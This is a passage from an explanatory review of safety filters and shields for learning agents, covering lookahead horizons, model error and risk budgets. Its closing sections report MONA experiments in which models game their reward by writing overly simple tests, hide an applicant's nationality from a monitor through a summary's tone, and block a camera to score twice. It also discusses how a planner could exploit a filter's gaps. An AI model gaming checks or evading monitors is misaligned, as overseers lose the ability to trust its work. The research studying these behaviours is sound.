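where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the player can always move. The table gives results over 300 games while the player was still learning.

| Ghosts | Maze size | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
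|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 7 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 3 | 17 × 10 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 4 | 27 × 25 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead cannot keep the player from being surrounded before winning. The shield still helped the player survive longer and collect more points. They did not try a longer lookahead, and the mazes grew along with the number of ghosts, so their table of results does not isolate the effect of the lookahead.

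### From 6 steps to 200

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested lookahead length more directly. They varied the horizon h from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. Their shield learns the probabilities of different outcomes as the agent explores. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for h steps with at least 95% probability. If no action meets this standard, it allows only the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

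Horizon length made a large difference in two of the environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but may lead to an unsafe state, then follows that road for 100 steps. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table gives the percentage of unsafe runs and the average reward after training.

| Horizon h | Crossroads: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
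|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In Crossroads, increasing the horizon from 6 to 75 steps did not reduce the danger, but a horizon of 100 steps eliminated it. The agent can avoid the risky road only at its first choice. At h = 75, the shield still allowed that road, so it must have estimated the risk over the first 75 steps at 5% or less. Most of the 40.1% risk therefore seems to come after step 75.

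In Gravity, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward. The probability of staying safe for h steps can only fall as h grows, so under a fixed 5% limit, a longer horizon rules out more actions.

The shield applies the 5% limit afresh at every step and does not count the risks the agent has already taken, so the limit does not cap the risk of a whole run. For example, an agent that took a 5% risk in each of twelve successive six-step periods would fail 46% of the time. This may help explain why nearly half of the runs in Gravity were unsafe at the shortest horizon.

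The horizon hardly affected safety in the other three environments. In a test with aircraft, where each run lasted only 20 steps, about 8% of runs were unsafe at every horizon. The rate stayed between 3.1% and 4.9% when the agent had to walk around a predator, and between 3.3% and 3.9% when it had to avoid holes in the ground. The results from these three environments alone would give a designer no safety reason to look more than six steps ahead.

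## What happens when the filter's model is cruder than the planner's?

Filters often use simpler models than planners do, because they have to check each action before the machine carries it out. This is safe if the simpler model's predictions include everything that can really happen. If the model leaves out something real, the filter lets harmful actions through, and simulating more steps often doesn't help.

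### How prediction errors grow

A filter that simulates several steps uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so its errors build up. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after k steps of the same actions. Two things contribute to the error after the next step:

- The model starts from the wrong state. If one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, this contributes at most L·e_k.
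- The model also predicts the step itself wrongly, by at most ε.

The new error is therefore at most L·e_k + ε. If the filter measures the present state exactly, e_0 is zero, e_1 is at most ε, e_2 is at most ε(1 + L), and in general

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is 1, the sum is kε. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers systems with random behaviour. They showed that L can be the smaller of the model's and the real system's growth factors. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

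| Growth factor L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 455 |

In the doubling system described earlier, a small model error can make the filter miss irrecoverable states however far it looks ahead. The system's state x becomes 2x + u at each step, where u is between −1 and 1, and every state above 1 is irrecoverable. Suppose the filter's model underestimates each new state by 0.01. In the model, the controller can then hold the system at 1.01 forever. From x = 1.005, the real system fails by step 11 whatever the controller does, but the filter finds a safe continuation for every H. Each extra step of lookahead halved the range of missed states when the model was exact, but with this model the filter always misses the states between 1 and 1.01.

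If the model instead overestimated each new state by 0.01, the filter would block some recoverable states just below 1 but let no additional harm through.

A more thorough search can make the problem worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. A filter that passes an action whenever it finds one safe continuation can do the same by accident, because an error in its model can make an unsafe continuation look safe.

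Probability estimates have a similar weakness, because approximate model-based shielding needs a more accurate model the further it looks ahead. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended that result to continuous states and actions. Whatever the lookahead, about 740 sampled futures are enough for the shield to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, but only if the model is accurate enough.

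### Leaving room for the error

The simplest remedy is to tighten the constraints so that each predicted state stays clear of the failure set by at least the error bound. For example, if a robot has to stay within 1 metre of the middle of a corridor, with ε = 1 centimetre and L = 1.2, the filter has to keep the predicted path within 93 centimetres of the middle at step 5 and within 13 centimetres at step 16. At step 17, the error bound exceeds 1 metre, so a filter with H = 17 rejects every plan. A filter that ignored the error could pass a 20-step plan that left the robot almost 2 metres from its predicted position.

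This calculation is too pessimistic for a filter that also corrects deviations from the planned path, like those Leeman and colleagues tested. If the corrections reduce L from 1.2 to 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres, and the filter can look any number of steps ahead. But the filter has to reserve some of the machine's power for the corrections, which leaves less for the planner.

The designer still needs to know ε, but a learned model may be accurate in familiar states and badly wrong elsewhere. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations. The filter then overestimates safety and may miss even kinds of failure that appeared in its training data.

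### Staying where the model is reliable

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) built a predictive filter that avoids plans whose outcomes its model cannot predict reliably. The model is an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task. Each network predicts the next state and how much it will vary by chance. Where the networks disagree, they probably had too little training data.

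For each state and action, the filter calculates roughly

certainty = variance from chance ÷ (variance from chance + variance from disagreement).

The certainty is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they disagree strongly. The filter accepts a plan only if it stays above a threshold along the whole path.

The filter also surrounds the planned path with ellipsoids that should contain every state the machine might reach. The ellipsoids grow with each step to allow for chance and approximations in the calculation. They must stay within the constraints, and the last one must fit inside the terminal set. This set starts small, but after each training run the filter adds states from which it has found a certified path back, so the planner can gradually explore more widely.

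The researchers ran 100,000 simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, and the system's states stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. For this test, they assumed they knew how large the random disturbances could be and how sharply the system's behaviour could change.

A simplified version of the filter then ran while agents learned to control a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables. The agents broke fewer constraints than with an earlier ensemble filter that had no certainty requirement, and earned similar rewards. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. However, the simplifications invalidate the formal guarantee, and the filter is still too slow to run on real machines.

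The filter uses the same ensemble that trains the planner, so its model is no cruder than the planner's. But this also means that errors in the ensemble affect both the filter and the planner. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, their predictions match and the certainty stays high.

### Recovering with a Gaussian process

Model predictive shielding, which checks that a backup controller could take over after the planner's next action, can also account for uncertainty in its model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The margin is wide where the model has little data.

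For each simulated step, the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the state with a chosen probability. Every ellipsoid must avoid the failure set, and the last one must also lie inside the backup controller's terminal set.

By the end of training, the shielded agent stayed safe in every test run on all ten simulated tasks. An agent trained with penalties for violations instead of a shield did so on only one. But the shielded agent committed violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was accurate. The researchers had also supplied the backup controller and its terminal set in advance.

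The tenth task involved Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. Although the backup controller had 100 steps to recover, the shield overrode the planner at every step. The robot still earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. The researchers attribute the constant overrides to the backup controller and the small region they could verify as safe, so a more accurate model alone would not have prevented them.

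### Small risks add up

Small risks accepted at every step can add up to a large one, as the Gravity experiment suggested. With an independent 1% risk per step, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A designer can avoid this by setting a risk limit for the whole run and dividing it among the steps. The chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the chances at each step, even if the risks are not independent. To keep the total to at most 10% over 100 steps, the designer can allow 0.1% per step. The Gaussian-process shield works this way. On Hopper, it allowed a risk of 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps, which guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe for the whole run if the proof's assumptions hold.

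Over a run of unlimited length, any constant risk per step above zero adds up to an infinite total. The total stays finite if the first step's allowance is divided by the square of the step number at each later step. But the filter can then allow only a millionth as much risk at step 1,000 as at step 1.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, avoid dividing up the risk. They define F(x) as the probability that the system will stay safe for the next T seconds from state x, then limit how fast F may fall. If the required probability is 90%, an action must satisfy

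expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − 0.9),

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and F = 0.95, F may fall at a rate of up to 0.05 per second. At F = 0.9, it may not fall at all on average.

This resembles the condition for a control barrier function, but it limits a probability instead of a distance from failure. The proof uses the average of F over all possible runs. This average starts above 0.9 and changes smoothly, and the condition prevents it from falling whenever it is at or below 0.9, so it never drops below 0.9.

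The researchers call the condition "myopically verifiable" because the controller only has to check the immediate future. F still contains a long lookahead, which the designer has to calculate in advance or estimate by sampling. In a simulation with one state variable, the researchers used 10,000 sampled paths for each estimate and always chose the riskiest action the condition allowed. The average safe probability stayed near 90%. Three other controllers limited the system's average movement or its risk over a very short time. Rare events accumulated, and the safe probability fell well below 90% with the settings tested.

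The guarantee covers the T seconds after each moment. If the run lasts much longer than T, the risk of at least one failure can still exceed 10%. If the model underestimates the disturbances, F will be too high from the start.

### Space the filter cannot see

Even a filter with an accurate model of the robot has no information about what lies beyond the range of the robot's sensors. A robot can treat unseen space as blocked, as Hsu and colleagues' exploring robot does, but an obstacle may still move into space that was clear a moment ago.

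*Policy Library CBF* tests its finite-horizon filter in a simulated hospital, where a robot shares narrow corridors with people and stretchers. The robot can detect moving obstacles up to 24 metres away if nothing blocks its view. The filter simulates each fallback policy for 7.2 seconds. The stretchers travel at 3 metres per second and the robot at up to 2.85, so a stretcher just out of range could reach an oncoming robot in about 4.1 seconds. The later part of the simulation may therefore be wrong even if the filter predicts every visible object perfectly. A new observation can also leave the robot without a safe fallback.

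The filter compensates by keeping many fallbacks available. Its library includes stopping, reversing, moving in 12 other directions and entering nearby rooms. Among the fallbacks that pass the simulation, it picks the one that leaves the planner the widest range of commands. The robot reached its goal in 86% of 100 tests. With gatekeeper, whose only fallback was to retrace the robot's route, it succeeded in 14%. The choice of fallback also mattered, since a version that used the library but picked the fallback requiring the smallest change to the planner's command succeeded in only 1%.

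*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains a neural network on many exact reachability solutions so that the filter can work in unfamiliar surroundings. At run time, the network uses the robot's current observation to estimate a correction, and the filter subtracts this from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle to estimate which states are safe. Because the correction is never negative, the filter never marks a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, even when the network is wrong. It may still pass a state from which the robot can no longer avoid hitting an obstacle. In simulations and on real robots, the learned functions improved collision avoidance most when planning horizons were short or obstacles were moving.

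### Late observations

Sensor data also takes time to reach the filter. If nothing else moves and the model is exact, a known delay does no harm, because the filter can calculate the present state from the last observation and the commands sent since. But people and other vehicles may have moved in the meantime.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes a shield from a safety game that includes the longest possible delay. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position that other agents could have reached since the last observation. In the paper's model of a pedestrian crossing, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer to the car than the latest observation shows, so the shield brakes earlier.

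In a driving simulator, the shields prevented every collision in the scenarios tested, though they sometimes braked for movements that never happened. The researchers also measured the effect of delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child who chases it. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
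| None | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected 37% less treasure than with no delay. The shield also took longer to prepare. For the pedestrian crossing, preparation time rose from 0.8 seconds with no delay to 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

### Variables missing from the model

Cautious margins work only for quantities that the model contains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on colour and thermal images succeeded in all 20 trials, but one trained on colour images alone failed in 85%, because colour images contain little information about temperature.

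As with the uncounted hits in Boxing, simulating further ahead would not have supplied the missing information. A planner with a thermal camera might detect the danger, but the filter would still check its actions without temperature data.

The researchers call this an estimation gap, because the filter cannot detect whether the harm is happening. In a prediction gap, the filter can detect the harm once it happens but lacks the information to predict it. In a second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle is full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

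Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a missing variable. A simple classifier using the colour images labelled 87% of the wax examples correctly, partly because most of the examples were safe. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe examples equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training with thermal images also helped a filter that had only a colour camera at run time, since the model could learn to associate temperature with what the camera shows. To address the prediction gap, the researchers adjusted the alarm threshold to allow for the model's past errors. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious.

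Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that some caution is unavoidable. If two real states look identical in the filter's model, the filter has to make the same decision in both. When an action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter must be wrong in at least one of them.

One way to measure how many safe actions a cruder filter must block is to group similar states and actions into cells. If the filter makes one decision per cell, it can block every recorded danger only by blocking each cell that contains one, including any safe actions there. For example, if 30 of 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, the filter has to block at least 30% of the safe actions.

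Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of training a safety filter in a visual navigation task. The filter blocked the fewest safe actions when it had its own neural network to process the observations, trained only to recognise danger. This network could recover details that the planner's model had discarded, so a filter may need a different model from the planner's, not just a more detailed one. But no network can recover information that the sensors never recorded, so a filter with only a colour camera must either lift some cool pans or leave some hot ones on the plate.

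## What does a planner gain by seeing further than its filter?

A filter with too short a lookahead or too crude a model passes some actions that lead to harm. Whether these gaps exist depends on the filter and the system it guards, and there are none if the filter looks ahead for longer than the system can delay an unavoidable failure. A gap does damage only if the planner proposes an action the filter wrongly passes, which depends on how far ahead the planner looks and on its objective.

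### A corridor with a delayed harm

Suppose an agent passes the entrance to a corridor once, on step 1, and either goes in or stays out. Going in gives a reward of 10 on step 4 and makes a harm on step 6 unavoidable. Staying out gives a reward of 1 on every step. A simulating filter detects the harm only if its lookahead horizon H is at least 6, so filters with a smaller H let the agent in.

The planner adds up the rewards within its planning horizon and picks the option with the larger total. The table compares a planner that ignores the harm with one that counts it as −20.

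| Planning horizon | Staying out | Entering, harm ignored | Entering, harm counted as −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | −10 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The planner that ignores the harm enters at any planning horizon from 4 to 9. At 10, entering and staying out are worth the same, and beyond that the steady income from staying out is worth more. The planner that counts the harm enters at a horizon of 4 or 5 and stays out at 6 or more.

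Longer planning can therefore raise or lower the danger. Extending the horizon from three steps to four makes both planners dangerous, because the reward then falls within the horizon. Adding two more steps makes the second planner safe, because the harm then falls within the horizon too. The first planner also becomes safe eventually, but only because the corridor's reward is so small. If the reward were 100, that planner would enter the corridor at any horizon from 4 to 99.

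The size of the penalty also matters. A planner that counted the harm as only −2 would still enter at horizons of 6 and 7, where entering is worth 8. A planner that gained 5 from the harm would enter at any horizon from 4 to 14.

A planner can exploit a gap in its filter without looking further ahead than the filter does. With H = 5 and a planning horizon of 4, the agent still enters, even though the filter looks further than the planner. With H = 5 and a planning horizon of 6, the planner looks further than the filter, but if it counts the harm as −20, it stays out without the filter's help. A planner is dangerous when its horizon includes the payment but it leaves out the harm or gives it too little weight, and a filter with H = 6 stops all such planners.

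### Playing against a short-sighted opponent

The planner in the corridor doesn't account for its filter. A planner that knew the filter's limits might gain more. Game theorists have studied the related problem of how much a player can win from an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead.

Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, the full version of work they first presented in 2015, analyse games with hidden information, such as poker. One player can reason about the whole game. The other looks k moves ahead and gives each position there a score h, which estimates how good it is. At each turn, this limited player picks an action that maximises

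expected value of h(position k moves later),

assuming that it will go on playing as well as it can by the same scores. It may change its plan at the next turn, when it can look one move deeper into the game. The unlimited player knows both k and h. It commits to a strategy in advance, and the limited player responds to that strategy.

The best strategy against such an opponent is easy to compute if the opponent looks only one move ahead, always knows the exact position, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or in the way that hurts the unlimited player most. The unlimited player's plans then cannot change which actions score highest for the opponent, so a computer can list those actions beforehand. If the opponent looks two or more moves ahead, or cannot tell some positions apart, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Kroer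 and Sandholm's algorithm solved most of their small poker games within seconds, but failed to solve a game with 1,935 positions within two hours.

They also asked whether accurate scores can make up for a short lookahead. In a game without hidden information, looking one move ahead is enough if every score is exact, much as an exact one-step filter needs no simulation. Poker is different because a good strategy has to balance bets on strong and weak hands across the whole game. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the unlimited player could profit from an opponent who looked one move ahead, even though that opponent knew the exact value of every position under perfect play. The profit disappeared when the opponent looked two moves ahead.

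Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, measured these gains in Kuhn poker and a slightly larger game with two kings and two jacks. They added random errors to the exact values, with larger errors for positions further from the end of the game. Each player puts in a stake of 1 at the start, and the table gives the unlimited player's expected winnings. If both sides played perfectly, that player would break even in the king-jack game and lose about 0.06 in Kuhn poker.

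| Game | Typical error in the opponent's scores | Opponent looks 1 move ahead | Opponent looks 2 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| King-jack | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| King-jack | 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Kuhn | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Kuhn | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

When the opponent's scores were nearly right, letting it look a second move ahead halved the unlimited player's winnings in one game and eliminated them in the other. In Kuhn poker, the second move made no difference when the scores were poor. Looking further ahead similarly doesn't help a filter whose model is inaccurate.

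These winnings assume that the unlimited player knows the opponent's scores to within 0.01. For scores with a typical error of 0.1, knowing them only to within 0.1 reduced the player's guaranteed winnings against the two-move opponent in the king-jack game from 0.67 to 0.05. Against the one-move opponent, they fell only from 1.35 to 1.33.

A strategy can score much lower when it relies on a wrong model of the opponent. In a separate test, Kroer and colleagues computed a strategy for guards patrolling a network against an intruder who could plan the whole game. The strategy should have scored 0.84 on average, but its score fell as low as 0.47 when the intruder's payoffs differed by up to 1 from the assumed ones.

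Like the limited player, a filter that simulates a few steps and then tests the final state depends on how well that test predicts what happens afterward. A planner that can identify the test's errors could in principle exploit them.

The comparison with poker fails in other ways too. Poker is zero-sum, but a planner usually gains nothing from the harm itself. The corridor planner that ignores the harm enters to get the 10, and would also enter if the corridor were safe. A poker player also controls only its own moves, while a filter makes the final decision on every action the planner proposes, so even the best planner can't exploit a filter that has no gaps.

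The unlimited player also starts with an almost exact description of its opponent, and few planners know their filters that well. The poker results show that a player with a short lookahead can lose heavily to a well-informed opponent, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary planner would use a filter's gaps.

### What a planner learns under a filter

A planner that learns by trial and error doesn't need a description of its filter. The filter is part of the planner's environment, so the planner learns which proposals earn reward with the filter in place.

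This arrangement need not make the planner worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers a perfect filter, which allows every action that is certain to keep the system in a recoverable state and replaces any other action with an allowed one. The paper proves that, as long as the filter stays on, the best policy under it earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never risks failure.

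In the proof, φ(s, a) is the action the filter carries out when the planner proposes a in state s. The best achievable long-run value V under the filter satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(next state)] },

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over possible next states. As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through all the safe actions and no others. The equation is therefore the same as one that allows the planner to choose only among safe actions, and it has a single solution. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments will also find it in the filtered one, provided that it still explores enough.

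The theorem assumes that training starts in recoverable states, that the rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is the most demanding assumption. The theorem compares the planner only with other safe planners, so a filter can still reduce reward when harmful actions would earn more. For example, a perfect filter would stop the corridor agent from collecting its reward of 10. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

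A filter that is too strict, like the toy car's filter with H = 3 and a terminal set, prevents the planner from ever learning to use some safe actions. If the filter is too lenient, φ(s, a) includes some harmful actions, and a planner whose reward leaves out the harm may learn to prefer them.

The paper used approximate filters to test the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. Inside a walled area, the car drove past four pillars to a target in one task and drove fast around a circle in the other. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a collision. With this filter, the car never hit anything during training in five runs of each task. It had some collisions with a one-step filter based on a learned value function, but fewer than with two methods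 that used no filter.

The filtered planners ended up scoring at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the planner with the simulating filter learned faster and scored clearly higher, likely because fast driving near the wall often leads to crashes and the filter left more training time for useful driving.

### Removing the filter

A planner can also come to depend on its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving that space. A predictive safety filter planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

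The researchers combined three changes to the training. They passed every action through the filter, started each flight from a state where the filter could find a valid plan, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrected an action. The penalty was a chosen weight times the squared size of the correction. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
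|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the planner relied on the filter's corrections and flew very badly once the filter was removed. With a penalty weight of 10, its average score was the same with and without the filter, but its scores varied much more without it. Every planner, including those with heavy penalties, broke some limits without a filter.

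The filtered score improved only modestly. A planner trained without a filter, but with a small penalty for breaking limits, scored 210.3 when the researchers added the filter afterwards. The large difference was in violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan.

Each planner flew a real drone five times with the filter on, for 15 seconds per flight. The planner trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375, one trained with a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264.

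*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar dependence in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake travels through a maze of corridors, eats apples of its own colour and tries not to collide with the other. While the shielded snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates how likely each exit from the next junction is to lead to a collision within the next 15 steps, then blocks the riskier exits.

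The researchers trained agents with a reward that encouraged cutting off the other snake, a risky way to win. They then counted wins in 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

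With the shield removed, the agent trained under it won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without it. An unshielded agent learns that a move is dangerous by making it and losing. A shield blocks the move first, so the agent never experiences that loss and can still rate the move highly.

Penalizing the agent 100 points for every blocked move removed only part of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. It applies to moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

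With the shield in place, all four agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. A simpler agent that trained under the shield won 96 of 100 shielded games, compared with 54 for an agent that trained without it.

Training under a filter therefore makes sense if the filter stays on and has no gaps. The experiments did not test a filter with a known gap, but the Snake results suggest that a planner may not have learned to avoid a harm it never encountered in training, even when the filter fails to block it. To make such failures rarer, Könighofer and colleagues recommend that the filter look further ahead than the number of steps between two neighbouring decisions. In their game, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second.

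### Shortening the planner's horizon

Instead of extending the filter's lookahead, a designer can shorten the planner's. But simply cutting it off can make the planner more dangerous. In the corridor, a planner that counts the harm as −20 is safe with a horizon of 6 but dangerous with a horizon of 5. With a horizon of 1 the planner stays out, but it would not learn anything whose benefits come later.

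*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the horizon short without losing all foresight. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to consider one step at a time. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, judges in advance how useful each action will be later, and the agent receives this judgement as part of its reward.

The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. The method addresses hacks that need several steps, such as an early action that makes a later check unreliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

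r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so the agent maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval has to be a prediction. If it depended on what happened after the action, the later rewards would be back in the formula.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing from preparing a hack for later.

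Staying out of the corridor earns a reward of 1 on the first step, and going in earns nothing. An overseer who knows nothing about the corridor has no reason to approve of going in, so the agent stays out. An overseer who expects the reward of 10 but overlooks the harm may approve, and the agent then goes in. MONA stops the agent from discovering the corridor through its own rewards, but it does not correct the overseer's mistakes.

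### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which poor programs could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both models tried the hack of writing overly simple tests during training, but only the ordinary one learned it.

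In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the nationality in the applications made the model's performance fall sharply. Nationality had influenced the decision through the tone of the summary. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The results were similar in all five training runs.

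This comes close to a planner that looks further ahead than its filter, because the monitor judged only the first step while ordinary training rewarded the two steps together. However, the monitor penalized the model instead of blocking its output, and it may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on through its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

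The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it recorded a box going in. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could get a higher total by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the MONA researchers released for a neural-network version of this game. After ordinary training, in 91.5% of games the agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. With MONA and exact approval, it never used this hack and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

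Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to try horizons between one step and the whole game. The agent counted its own rewards for a set number of steps and the overseer's approval after that. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera, though a designer would have to find one.

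### What MONA costs

An agent that optimises one step at a time will almost always earn less measured reward than one that optimises the whole task. This helps when the measure is wrong, as in the programming test, but is a loss when the measure is right. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

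In January 2025, the researchers thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer understand, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The method does not prevent a hack that fits into one step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. It also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model may have acquired long-term aims another way, and Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a short-sighted training objective does not guarantee a short-sighted agent.

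Basing approval on observed results can bring the hack back. In a further loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the agent's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The agent soon learned to write summaries that swayed the copy according to nationality, although it still optimised only one step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

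Heath tested the camera game with approval that came from a trained model. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the hack, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

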